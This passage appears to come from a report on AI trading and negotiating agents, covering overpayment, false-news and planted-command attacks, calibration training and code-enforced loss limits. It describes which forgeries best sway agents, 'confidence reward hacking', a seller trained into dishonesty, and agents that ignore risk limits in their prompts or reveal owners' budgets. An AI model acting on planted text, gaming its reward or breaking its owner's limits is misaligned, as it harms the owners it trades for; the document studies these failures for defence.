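An owner sees the price their agent got but not the price a better agent would have got. The participants in Project Deal knew more than most customers would, because they saw the results of all four markets before completing the survey. Missed deals are even harder to notice than bad prices, since they usually leave the owner nothing to look at.

An owner who keeps careful records may need a long time to detect that an agent is overpaying. Suppose the agent overpays by $2.45 per purchase on average, and the errors in the owner's estimates of fair prices have a standard deviation of $10. The owner would need about 130 purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a standard statistical test. A large retailer that deals with thousands of copies of the agent could collect that much data in a day.

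Until owners notice such a loss, they have no reason to switch models, rewrite their instructions or complain to the developer. The developer may not notice either if it judges the agent by how satisfied its users are. By contrast, the Project Vend shop's losses appeared in its accounts, so Anthropic could see them and gave the agent better cost data and a procedure for setting prices.

A buyer's accounts show what it paid for each purchase, but not whether the seller would have accepted less. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent in Zhu and colleagues' study that had $500 to spend on an iPhone typically priced at $1,000, and bought it for $900. That mistake is obvious because the agent went $400 over budget. With a $1,000 budget, the same purchase would have looked like a $100 saving, even if the seller would have accepted $700.

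## How do adversaries make an agent too sure of something false?

A seller who can't find an overconfident buyer can try to create one. As in the earlier example, an agent that correctly gives an event a 70% chance will turn down a $1 contract at 85 cents. To get it to buy, the seller can attack its instructions by planting a command in the text it reads, or attack its evidence by publishing a false story that makes the event look more likely. The seller can also leave the evidence alone and tamper with the confidence the agent reports, raising it from 0.70 to 0.90.

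Tampering with an agent's reported probability matters most when another program uses it to decide how much to stake. At a price of 60 cents, the Kelly stake is 25% of the agent's wealth if it reports 0.70 and 75% if it reports 0.90. An agent that obeys a planted command, however, may not believe anything false.

### Why false news works better than false commands

A filter can look for planted commands, because ordinary news doesn't contain orders to a trading program. But a false report that a regulator is investigating a company can be identical to a true one, and an agent that trades on news is supposed to act on such reports. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena argue that, as a result, a filter that reads only the text can't catch more forgeries without also blocking more real news.

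One study tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, in roughly 10,000 decisions about 15 US stocks. The agent saw prices, technical indicators and news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. An attack succeeded if it changed the order the agent would otherwise have placed. Planted commands succeeded 14% of the time and fabricated information 62%. Random variation can't explain these changes, because the order never changed in 150 repeats without an attack.

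Invented facts worked best, at 79%, and vague claims about investors' mood worked worst, at 51%. In a separate test based on realistic types of event, 87% of the changed orders went in the direction the false story implied.

Surface signs of credibility made a large difference. One false claim worked 100% of the time, but 0% once the researchers removed either its source or its urgent tone. They tried each wording on only one stock, so this result may not hold generally. It is partly sensible for the agent to trust an unsourced claim less, but anyone can add a source's name to a false claim. Genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so a filter based on these features would hide real events from the agent too.

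The attacks' success also depended on what the agent had planned. Fake indicator readings changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. When it had planned to buy, the real indicators already supported the purchase, and the fake ones rarely outweighed them. Invented facts worked in both situations. With the same model, attacks succeeded 70% of the time under an aggressive trading setting and 28% under a cautious one. In a small test, placing the false item among as many as 240 other headlines made no difference.

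Larger models helped only a little. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-4o ignored fake indicators, which it could compare with the real ones, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions. Invented facts changed only 43% of GPT-5's decisions, but fake indicators succeeded against it 60% of the time.

How researchers present an attack can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its order when a false item came at the end of the news, labeled as adversarial, but it changed its order 46% of the time when the same item came first as an ordinary headline.

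### Review helps and debate doesn't

Wang and Saxena also divided the work among several agents. The table shows how often false information changed the final order, averaged over five kinds of attack on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | Orders changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three separate analysts, then a reviewer who combines their views, then trader | 9% |
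| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

The false story appeared in an analyst's output in every run, so none of these arrangements filtered it out early. With hierarchical review, the trader received a hedged summary that weighed the story against the other analysts' findings, and usually declined to act. In the debates, the analysts eventually appeared to agree about the story, and the trader acted on their agreement.

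A team that seldom trades would also look hard to fool, so the researchers compared each team's decisions under attack with its decisions without one. The results barely changed for the team of separate analysts (10%) and got worse for the debaters (84%). But without an attack, the single agent and the team of separate analysts each wanted to trade only one of the eight stocks, so the test could have missed a small difference in caution.

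### What a changed trade can and can't show

A changed order shows that the agent's estimate crossed some threshold, but not how sure the agent is. Suppose a share costs $100 and would fall to $70 if a report were true. An agent that gives the report a 10% chance of being true values the share at $97, so it can reasonably sell everything while the price is still $100. An agent that is 99% sure would place the same order. Wang and Saxena didn't record stated probabilities, so their results can't distinguish between these two cases.

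The owner of a misled agent may not lose money either. In a replay of two months of trading on six stocks, with a starting balance of $10,000, a stream of false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average because the stocks happened to rise. False bad news cost it $309. A counterparty could profit from such predictable orders, but it would need money to trade with. The attacker in this study could only post.

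*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured agents' returns and how heavily they concentrated their money. The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks in a replay of one October. An agent that chose its own tools and steps returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when the researchers added false news. Its largest holding averaged 26% of its portfolio without news, 43% with real news and 41% with the false news added. The agent therefore seems to have bet about as heavily when some of its news was false, though the researchers didn't ask how confident it was.

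A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept its largest holding at 13% on average and returned 5.8% despite the false news. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence partly protected it. The low concentration supports this, but the return is weak evidence because the same type of agent returned only about 1% in their other runs without an attack.

Corrupting an agent's records of its own account did far more damage. When the researchers made the fixed-sequence agent believe that it still held shares it had sold, it kept selling them and lost 61%. They made the other agent believe that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying. It took a larger risk than it knew, but earned a higher return than normal because the stock went up.

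An agent can also look robust because it hardly reacts to anything. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added noise and false signals to cryptocurrency prices. The scores of seven of the 12 models hardly changed, probably because these models traded very little or followed a fixed strategy. Gemma 3 27B did best overall, but its score fell from 63 with clean prices to 34 with random noise.

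### False news and stated probabilities

Forecasting experiments give more direct evidence of overconfidence, because they measure how much false stories change the forecast probability. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added fabricated articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones and tested three forecasting systems on 500 questions with known answers. Five false articles per question moved the forecasts 0.13 to 0.22 further towards the attacker's side than five balanced articles on the same topic. When the false articles argued against the original forecast, the most accurate system's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37.

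One question was whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The market price implied a 9% chance, and a forecaster's estimate was 15%. After five false articles, the estimate rose to 95%. An agent that trusted this forecast would have considered any price below 95 cents a bargain, but the contract paid nothing.

These systems used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters and forecast badly even without an attack. Only 15% of the events happened, and a constant forecast of 0.15 would have beaten every system. The systems overestimated the probability of most events so much that false articles arguing that an event wouldn't happen slightly improved the Brier scores of the two systems tested with them.

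An attempt to improve calibration made one forecasting system easier to mislead. Lu and Zhang told it to pay more attention to base rates and keep only the most relevant articles. Its calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.24, but false articles moved its forecasts by 0.22 instead of 0.18. The false articles were highly relevant, so the stricter filter mostly removed real ones. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it could keep were false, compared with 4.1 of ten under the looser filter.

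False articles moved the forecasts by 0.21 whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's finding that removing a source could stop an attack completely. They suggest that a trading agent gives weight to sources that a forecaster ignores. The tests also differed, since Lu and Zhang replaced one publisher's label with another, while Wang and Saxena removed the source from the sentence itself.

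*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model read one fabricated article that contradicted its forecast, it switched to the article's side 74% to 82% of the time. A genuine article in its place changed the forecast a third as often.

A false article can affect a forecast only if the agent finds it, and better forecasting systems search more widely. The researchers rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one that xAI based on its Grok model, from their published descriptions. Each has several agents search for news and then combines their forecasts. The table compares them with a system that searches once. Reversals are the share of forecasts opposing the false article that switched to its side.

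| | Stocks: found the article | Stocks: reversals | Politics: found the article | Politics: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 33% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 90% | 41% | 97% | 74% |

The stock results are much less clear than the politics results. The single-search system reversed 33% of its opposing stock forecasts but found the article in only 17% of runs, so many of those reversals were probably ordinary variation between runs.

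The researchers also published two false articles that argued for opposite outcomes. The models followed whichever article they gave more weight and made a more extreme forecast than they had without either, though the researchers had expected them to become unsure. Changing the order of the articles could produce the opposite forecast. The models mentioned the conflict in their written explanations but didn't account for it in their final numbers.

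An owner who checks only how often the forecasts are right could miss such an attack. The attacker in this study had no special knowledge of the future, so the false articles moved the forecasts toward the actual outcome about as often as away from it. But a counterparty could profit by selling the agent contracts that the false news had led it to overvalue.

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences, a filter that removes suspicious passages and a method that makes separate forecasts from separate parts of the archive and takes the median. Each defence alone stopped a single false article, but simple changes to the attack got past it. Together they withstood four false articles but not 16. The combination also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, discarded 39% of the genuine news and needed 48 model calls instead of one. Splitting up the archive is possible only if the agent's owner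 controls it, so the median method can't be used for an agent that searches the open web.

### Attacks on the reported number

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks on the confidence that models state with their answers. The researchers slightly reworded questions or added text to the model's instructions, aiming to lower the stated confidence without changing the question's meaning. The main tests used two old models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B.

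The most effective rewording method lowered confidence on 43% of questions, by an average of 18 percentage points on those questions. It also changed 42% of correct answers and 74% of incorrect ones. The same method changed only 13% of GPT-4o's correct answers. Adding text to the instructions lowered average confidence by up to 30 points in one test, but the effect varied widely.

The researchers found that these attacks lowered the models' confidence and left them underconfident overall. They expect that attacks could also raise confidence, but with less effect because confidence usually starts high. A counterparty can exploit an underconfident agent too, by buying contracts that the agent prices too low.

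The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to how much information it had. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence changed by less than 15 points, even though the answers changed increasingly often. But asking for more or less confidence had a very large effect.

None of the standard defences tested worked well. Paraphrasing the prompt and making random changes to it did little to undo the attacks, and altered the stated confidence even when there was no attack. In one case without an attack, paraphrasing raised average confidence by 25 points. Two filters for suspicious text missed most of the successful attacks in most tests.

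The more recent *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests seven ways of measuring confidence in models that read images, using images altered in ways designed to leave the model's answer unchanged. Owners who check only whether the answers are right wouldn't notice this kind of attack. Neither study examines whether persuasion over several turns can make a model steadily more confident. Wang and Saxena come closest with their debating analysts, but they recorded the analysts' trades, not their confidence.

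### One headline and hundreds of agents

If many agents react to a false story in the same way, their combined orders can move the price. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first asked three recent models what to do with 300 shares of a company after an unsourced report that it was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

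The researchers then built a simulated market in which each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and sold as often as the real models had. Other traders bought when the price fell below the share's true value of $100. Without any agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more.

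With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10% on average before recovering, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. Selling the agents' combined 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price in this market by only 2.6%, but the agents sold within about four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the report could profit without knowing anything about the company.

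The simulated market is small, and crashing a larger one would take more agents. The number needed also depends on timing. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, while 600 crashed it in 97%.

Automatically freezing new orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for a model to respond, limited the average drop to 1.1%. Requiring a second source before the agents acted on the report prevented them from moving the price at all, because the false report had only one source. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs, because the price fell too gradually.

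Wang and Saxena also showed the models hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time on a false press release that had cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. Another hoax was a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, which reported explosions at the White House. Luna almost always held its shares after reading it, usually on the grounds that the report was unconfirmed. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when the tweet named Barack Obama, and often identified it as a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time. It had apparently relied on recall of the incident, which wouldn't help it with a new hoax.

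### Would a calibrated reader be fooled too?

A well-calibrated agent would also change its mind after reading a convincing forgery. Suppose 80 of every 100 reports that a company is under investigation are true. A calibrated agent that sees such a report should be 80% confident in it. If that report is false, the agent is wrong, but its forecast was reasonable given what it knew.

This agent can still lose money every time it trades with someone who planted the report it relies on. Someone who plants a false report of an investigation can sell the agent a $1 contract on that investigation for 75 cents and keep the money, because the contract will pay nothing. The agent is calibrated across all reports, but not across those its counterparty planted.

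Calibration helps more if the agent learns how common forgeries have become. If forgers add 60 false reports to the original 100, only 80 of the 160 are true, and a calibrated agent should assign each report a 0.50 probability of being true. It will then refuse to pay 75 cents. But it will give too little weight to each of the 80 true reports, so the forgers have made its news less useful even though they no longer fool it.

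The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than their success rates make them seem. The comparison with genuine articles doesn't prove miscalibration either, because those articles may have reported less striking events, which should change a forecast less.

The models' response to the two opposing articles is harder to explain as that of a calibrated reader, since the order of the articles is no evidence of which is true. When asked to spot fabrications, Zhang and Stadie's models also flagged nearly half of the genuine news as fake. A reader that has this much trouble telling real news from fake should discount both articles, yet the models usually followed the false one.

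A better test would mix true and false reports in known proportions and check the agent's calibration on them. If half were false and the agent gave every report a 90% chance of being true, it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

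## Can training make an agent harder to exploit?

Training can make an agent much harder to exploit through the kinds of questions it was trained on. The protection is weaker on unfamiliar questions, which a counterparty has good reason to choose. Most of the experiments also use models far smaller than those that trade with real money.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

An owner can remove contradictions without any training, by adjusting the agent's probabilities before it trades on them. In the three share-price forecasts from Andrews and Sarkar, the third probability should be the sum of the first two. The table shows the nearest coherent set.

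| | Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.4000 | 0.4111 |
| Small rise | 0.3833 | 0.3944 |
| Either | 0.8167 | 0.8056 |

The correction removes the counterparty's guaranteed profit. It also improves the average Brier score for the three forecasts whatever the share price does, as the earlier theorem implies, but only by about 0.0001. It uses no new information about the share, so if the model was right about the small fall and the small rise, and wrong only about the combination, the correction makes two good forecasts slightly worse.

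Dragonevskiy applied this kind of correction to 206 pairs of claims. Reconciling claims with their negations raised the share that the model judged correctly from 53% to 61%, but reconciling two wordings of the same claim lowered it from 50% to 47%. The drop is compatible with the theorem, which concerns squared errors. Suppose a model assigns a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Changing both to 0.45 improves the Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.3025, but the model now rates the claim as more likely false than true in both wordings.

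In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten checks and then built a forecaster that corrects itself. One check requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. They score each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker that starts from the model's probabilities. A model that gives an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60 scores about 0.01, which counts as a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds.

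OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. Models that did better on the checks tended to forecast more accurately. On one set of questions, the correlation between the conditional-probability check and the Brier score was 0.92. But some other checks predicted accuracy poorly, and Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models.

One self-correcting forecaster takes a question, generates related ones and asks GPT-4o mini for the probability of each. It then replaces the answers with the consistent set that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the originals. For example, if the model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60, the corrected probabilities are about 0.45 and 0.55. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used for correction, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy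 or its consistency on other checks.

Corrected forecasts can still fail the chosen check. If the forecasts are 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a rewording of it and 0.7 for a rewording of that, correcting each against the next gives 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. Repeating the correction helps, but each round at least doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds require at least 16 for a single question.

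### Training against an artificial trader

Dragonevskiy tried to train the contradictions out of the model itself. Each step of the training works like this:

1. A program generates claims whose logical connections it knows, such as a claim and its negation, or the same claim in Russian and in English.
2. The model gives a probability for each claim.
3. An artificial trader finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit at those probabilities.
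4. The program adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty, which combines the trader's profit with a penalty for wrong answers to factual questions.

For a claim and its negation, the model can reduce the trader's profit by moving the total of its two probabilities closer to 1.

In the first experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median profit on negations fell from 23.7 cents per $1 staked to 0.3 cents, even for claims that were not in the training data. But two of the four runs collapsed, and the resulting models did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which the model gave everything a probability of 0.5, and one in which it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Anyone who knows the facts can still profit from either kind of model, although a trader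 who looks only for contradictions can't.

Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term that penalises the squared error of the model's probability whenever the program can determine whether a claim is true. The table shows the trader's profit per $1 staked, averaged over ten runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Profit on negations | Profit on rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 cents | 9.7 cents |
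| Facts only | 28.2 cents | 11.6 cents |
| Facts and calibration term | 11.8 cents | 13.7 cents |
| Facts, calibration term and trader | 0.15 cents | 4.1 cents |

The calibration term alone more than halved the profit on negations, compared with training on facts only, but reducing the profit on rewordings required the trader. Eight of the ten runs with all three penalties met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. These models also answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% after training on facts only, so the extra protection did not measurably reduce accuracy.

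In these runs, a formula found the best bets, which is possible only when the program knows how the claims are related. Dragonevskiy also tried a small neural network as the trader. Given four real opportunities and four worthless decoys at a time, all unlabeled, the network learned to place 75% of its stakes on the real ones. The model trained against this network ended up about as hard to exploit as the one trained against the formula.

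A counterparty can choose its own wording, so it matters whether the protection extends to new phrases. In a second family of models, Dragonevskiy tested a form of negation that did not appear in training. The median profit was 0.5 cents per $1 staked, compared with 12.6 cents for models trained on facts only.

The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters. With the settings from the smaller model, one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard. Four more runs with different settings all avoided collapse. This is encouraging, but four runs are too few to establish that changing the settings prevents it.

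An agent can also look coherent because it is nearly certain of everything. The original 7-billion-parameter model gave one side a probability of about 95% or more in roughly nine out of ten answers, which left few contradictions to find. But if it assigns a probability of 99% to claims of which only 70% are true, a counterparty can sell it $1 contracts on those claims for 98 cents each and make an average of 28 cents per contract.

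All this work comes from a single author, who used small models and claims built from templates, and nobody has tried the method on ordinary text. Andrews and Sarkar suggest a similar approach that uses the guaranteed profit on a whole set of forecasts as a training signal, but they did not train a model this way.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Removing contradictions doesn't cure overconfidence, so other researchers train for calibration directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident it is, which encourages confident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

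reward = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the model's stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 0.70, and 0.45 if it states 0.90. In general, a model that accurately states its chance of success p earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

A badly designed reward can encourage wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". If the reward consists only of the Brier penalty, the model above scores −0.21 on average when it answers as well as it can, but 0 when it gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a point for right answers fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic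 score. With the logarithmic score, a model with a 50% chance of being right averages −0.19 when it answers as well as it can and almost 0 when it deliberately answers wrong.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this and show that some of these push models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. An owner who worries more about overpaying than missing good deals might prefer an underconfident buying agent, but the same agent could sell too cheaply.

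Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a separate classifier to judge its answers.

| | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
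| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely affected accuracy on similar questions, which was 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But a calibration error of 0.21 is about the same as that of the agent that says 0.90 for events that happen 70% of the time. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in rival answers also tended to add up to more than 1, so a trader could make a Dutch book against it if it bet at those numbers.

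Training an agent to search the web can also make it more confident in wrong answers, because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers to one set of general-knowledge questions rose from 88% without search to 95% after it was trained to use search. When the model learned to run code for mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell, perhaps because faulty code often produces an error message.

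Calibration rewards helped these agents too, but the plain Brier version cut one 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. In theory, the agent should still try its best, but when it has only a 10% chance of being right, trying raises its average reward by just 0.01 compared with giving up. Xuan and colleagues designed a reward that is always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, the agent's accuracy was 45.5%, though its calibration error was 0.30 instead of 0.09. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained the same way cut its calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.44 to 0.15 with no loss of accuracy.

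An agent on a long task may need to know early whether it will fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent at each step for predicting whether it would eventually complete a household task in a text-based game. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning the low base rate, as only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. But the agent also got better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from those it wouldn't. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the reward.

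The agent learned which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail, although there were some signs that it could do this in another game. A trading agent with the same skill might learn that it is bad at forecasting drug approvals without learning which of those forecasts are wrong. It could still protect itself by refusing all contracts on drug approvals.

Owners who can't retrain an agent's model can use a separate model to estimate the agent's chance of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a simple model that uses the record of everything the agent did. Their method beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks.

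The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a proper scoring rule to forecast real events. It matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), forecasting models placed simulated bets at Polymarket prices. None had a better Brier score than the market, but all made a profit. Their profits show that the forecasts contained useful information, but, as in most of the trading tests described earlier, no counterparty could adapt to the models' mistakes.

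### Training an agent to bargain

Training an agent to bargain requires a reward that accounts for cases where no deal is the right result. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to negotiate when each side knows only its own reservation price. The models first imitated example negotiations, then trained with reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model.

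Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models captured, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deals but lost some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from an irrational acceptance. If an agent can pay up to $350 for a laptop and the seller needs $400, the agent should walk away, and the reward should make that clearly better than paying $400. They recommend an explicit penalty for breaking the reservation price, and practice against a wider range of opponents.

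A separate tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models suggests that training should teach agents to open aggressively and then concede enough to close. This strategy earned the most successful model both the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer.

Counterparties can train too. The seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit took all of an untrained buyer's gains and became less honest in the process. An agent that has practised against one fixed opponent may have learned only that opponent's habits, which would give it little protection against a seller that adapts.

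### When the opponent picks the questions

Calibration training reduces errors on the questions in the training data, but a counterparty can choose other questions, as the bookie in the earlier example did by selling only drug-approval contracts. A counterparty facing Damani and colleagues' model could search the unfamiliar sets for the topic where the model's error is highest. That error may be well above the average of 0.21 across those sets.

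An owner could search for the same weak spots, but testing many narrow topics takes a lot of data. Most tests group forecasts into bins, and Bairaktari and colleagues explain that the sampling error of such a test shrinks only with the cube root of the number of forecasts. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many forecasts, and the owner needs a separate sample for each topic.

Paleka and colleagues propose training against an adversary that chooses the consistency checks it predicts the agent will fail. This would make it harder for the agent to pass by learning a few checks or by answering 50% to every question, which satisfies several checks. But the adversary could look only for contradictions, so it would miss an agent whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other.

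It would also miss some contradictions, because no known method can check full coherence quickly in every case. Suppose three candidates are standing for one post and an agent gives each a 40% chance. A trader limited to two bets finds no contradiction, since any two of the probabilities add up to only 80%, but a trader who can make three bets can sell the agent a $1 contract on each candidate for 40 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1.

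Dragonevskiy shows that checking every combination up to a fixed size is feasible in principle, but the work grows quickly. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. Training on pairs may protect an agent against some larger combinations. After Dragonevskiy's models had trained only on pairs, the guaranteed profit on chains of three comparisons fell from 0.36 to 0.15 cents per $1 staked. In the first experiment, however, the profit on claims joined by "and", which also takes three bets, was 7 cents both before and after the training.

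## Which safeguards limit the losses of a deployed agent?

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes be wrong, so its owner needs ways to limit the losses from its errors. One way is to send the agent's orders through an ordinary program that blocks any that break fixed rules before they reach the market. These rules can limit losses whatever the cause of the error, but every rule also blocks some good deals.

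| Safeguard | Losses it mainly limits | Good deals it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price fixed in code | Those from weak bargaining and gullibility | Unusually good items priced above the limit |
| Caps on each order and on the total | Those from any cause | Part of every large, good bet |
| Required margin between estimate and price | Those from moderate miscalibration | Deals with a small real advantage |
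| Second source for news | Those from fabricated reports | Deals that depend on acting early |
| Human approval | Those from large, visible mistakes | Deals that expire before the owner answers |

### Limits the agent can't override

An agent may break limits that are set only in its instructions. In the negotiations that Sarker and colleagues studied, each agent had a private minimum score for accepting a deal. When agents built on GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning first, 67.8% of their agreements included a vote for a deal below the voter's own minimum, compared with 14.7% when they reasoned first. A short program could have added up the scores and blocked those votes without losing any worthwhile deals.

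A fixed reservation price helps less if it comes from the model's estimate. The laptop buyer in the earlier example would pay up to $450 because it overestimates the chance that the laptop works, and a program that enforces that limit will let it overpay. The owner could instead base the limit on recent sales of similar laptops, though the agent would then miss some laptops that are worth more than usual.

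In the live Prediction Arena test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues capped each model's position in any one market at 15% of its account, and their system rejected any trade the account couldn't pay for. Wang and colleagues note that these coded limits held, while the models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. All six models still lost money on Kalshi. A cap limits the loss from one decision but does little to limit the losses from a long run of ordinary trades.

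Wang and Saxena looked for loss limits in 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to respond. Seven of the designs have released code, which the researchers examined with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in three independent runs and with a separate pattern-matching program. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or any other loss limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, the only stop-loss is a number the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a risk-monitoring agent, but the released code contains neither.

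The audited systems are research prototypes that can't place real orders, and the audit doesn't cover commercial products. But anyone who connects one of these prototypes to a brokerage account will have the same gap in safeguards. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration, so an emergency stop has to bypass the model.

Regulators already require some limits on conventional trading algorithms. As Wang and Saxena note, US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU firms must be able to cancel all of an algorithm's open orders. But a credit limit won't stop an agent from losing money already in its owner's account.

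### One deceived order or twenty?

Suppose an agent has $20,000, and a seller plants a false report that convinces it that an event has a 95% chance of happening. The seller then offers it $1 contracts on the event for 75 cents, knowing they will pay nothing. If the agent sizes its bet by the Kelly criterion, it stakes 80% of its wealth and loses $16,000. If a program caps each order at 5% of the starting balance, the loss on that order is $1,000.

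The seller can repeat the trick, though, and twenty such orders lose the whole $20,000. If the program recalculates the 5% after each loss, twenty orders still lose nearly two-thirds of the money, leaving about $7,200.

The owner therefore needs a limit on the total as well. A $4,000 cap on all open positions would stop the agent after four orders. A rule that halts trading after a $2,000 loss might take effect too late, because the agent could place all twenty orders before any of the contracts fell in price. Wang and colleagues' program uses both kinds of limit. It caps each trade, the total at stake and the amount bet on any one event. It also closes a position that has lost too much and stops opening new ones when the account has fallen too far.

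A separate account also caps the total loss if the agent can't borrow, but the agent may lose everything in it, as Robinhood acknowledges in Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read the balances and positions in the customer's other accounts. Some of the shopping agents described earlier told sellers their budgets when asked, so an owner has reason to restrict what an agent can read as well as what it can spend.

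Caps also reduce the profit from good bets. In the earlier Kelly example, the calibrated agent's wealth grew at a rate of 0.020 per bet. If a cap limits each stake to 5% of the agent's wealth, that rate falls by more than half, to 0.009. The overconfident agent's wealth, which slowly shrank without the cap, also grows at 0.009 with it.

A stop-loss normally sells a holding once its price falls by a set amount. This may protect one owner, but it can deepen a crash when many agents hold the same stock. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than half when stop-losses were set at 3%, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

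One recommended safeguard is a limit that stops the agent from trading but doesn't sell its shares. Adding 400 agents based on DeepSeek deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, and a halt at a 3% loss, combined with a position cap, brought it back to 9.2%. The halt leaves owners holding a falling stock, but in this market that was better than selling. After true news cut the share's value by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who had held on.

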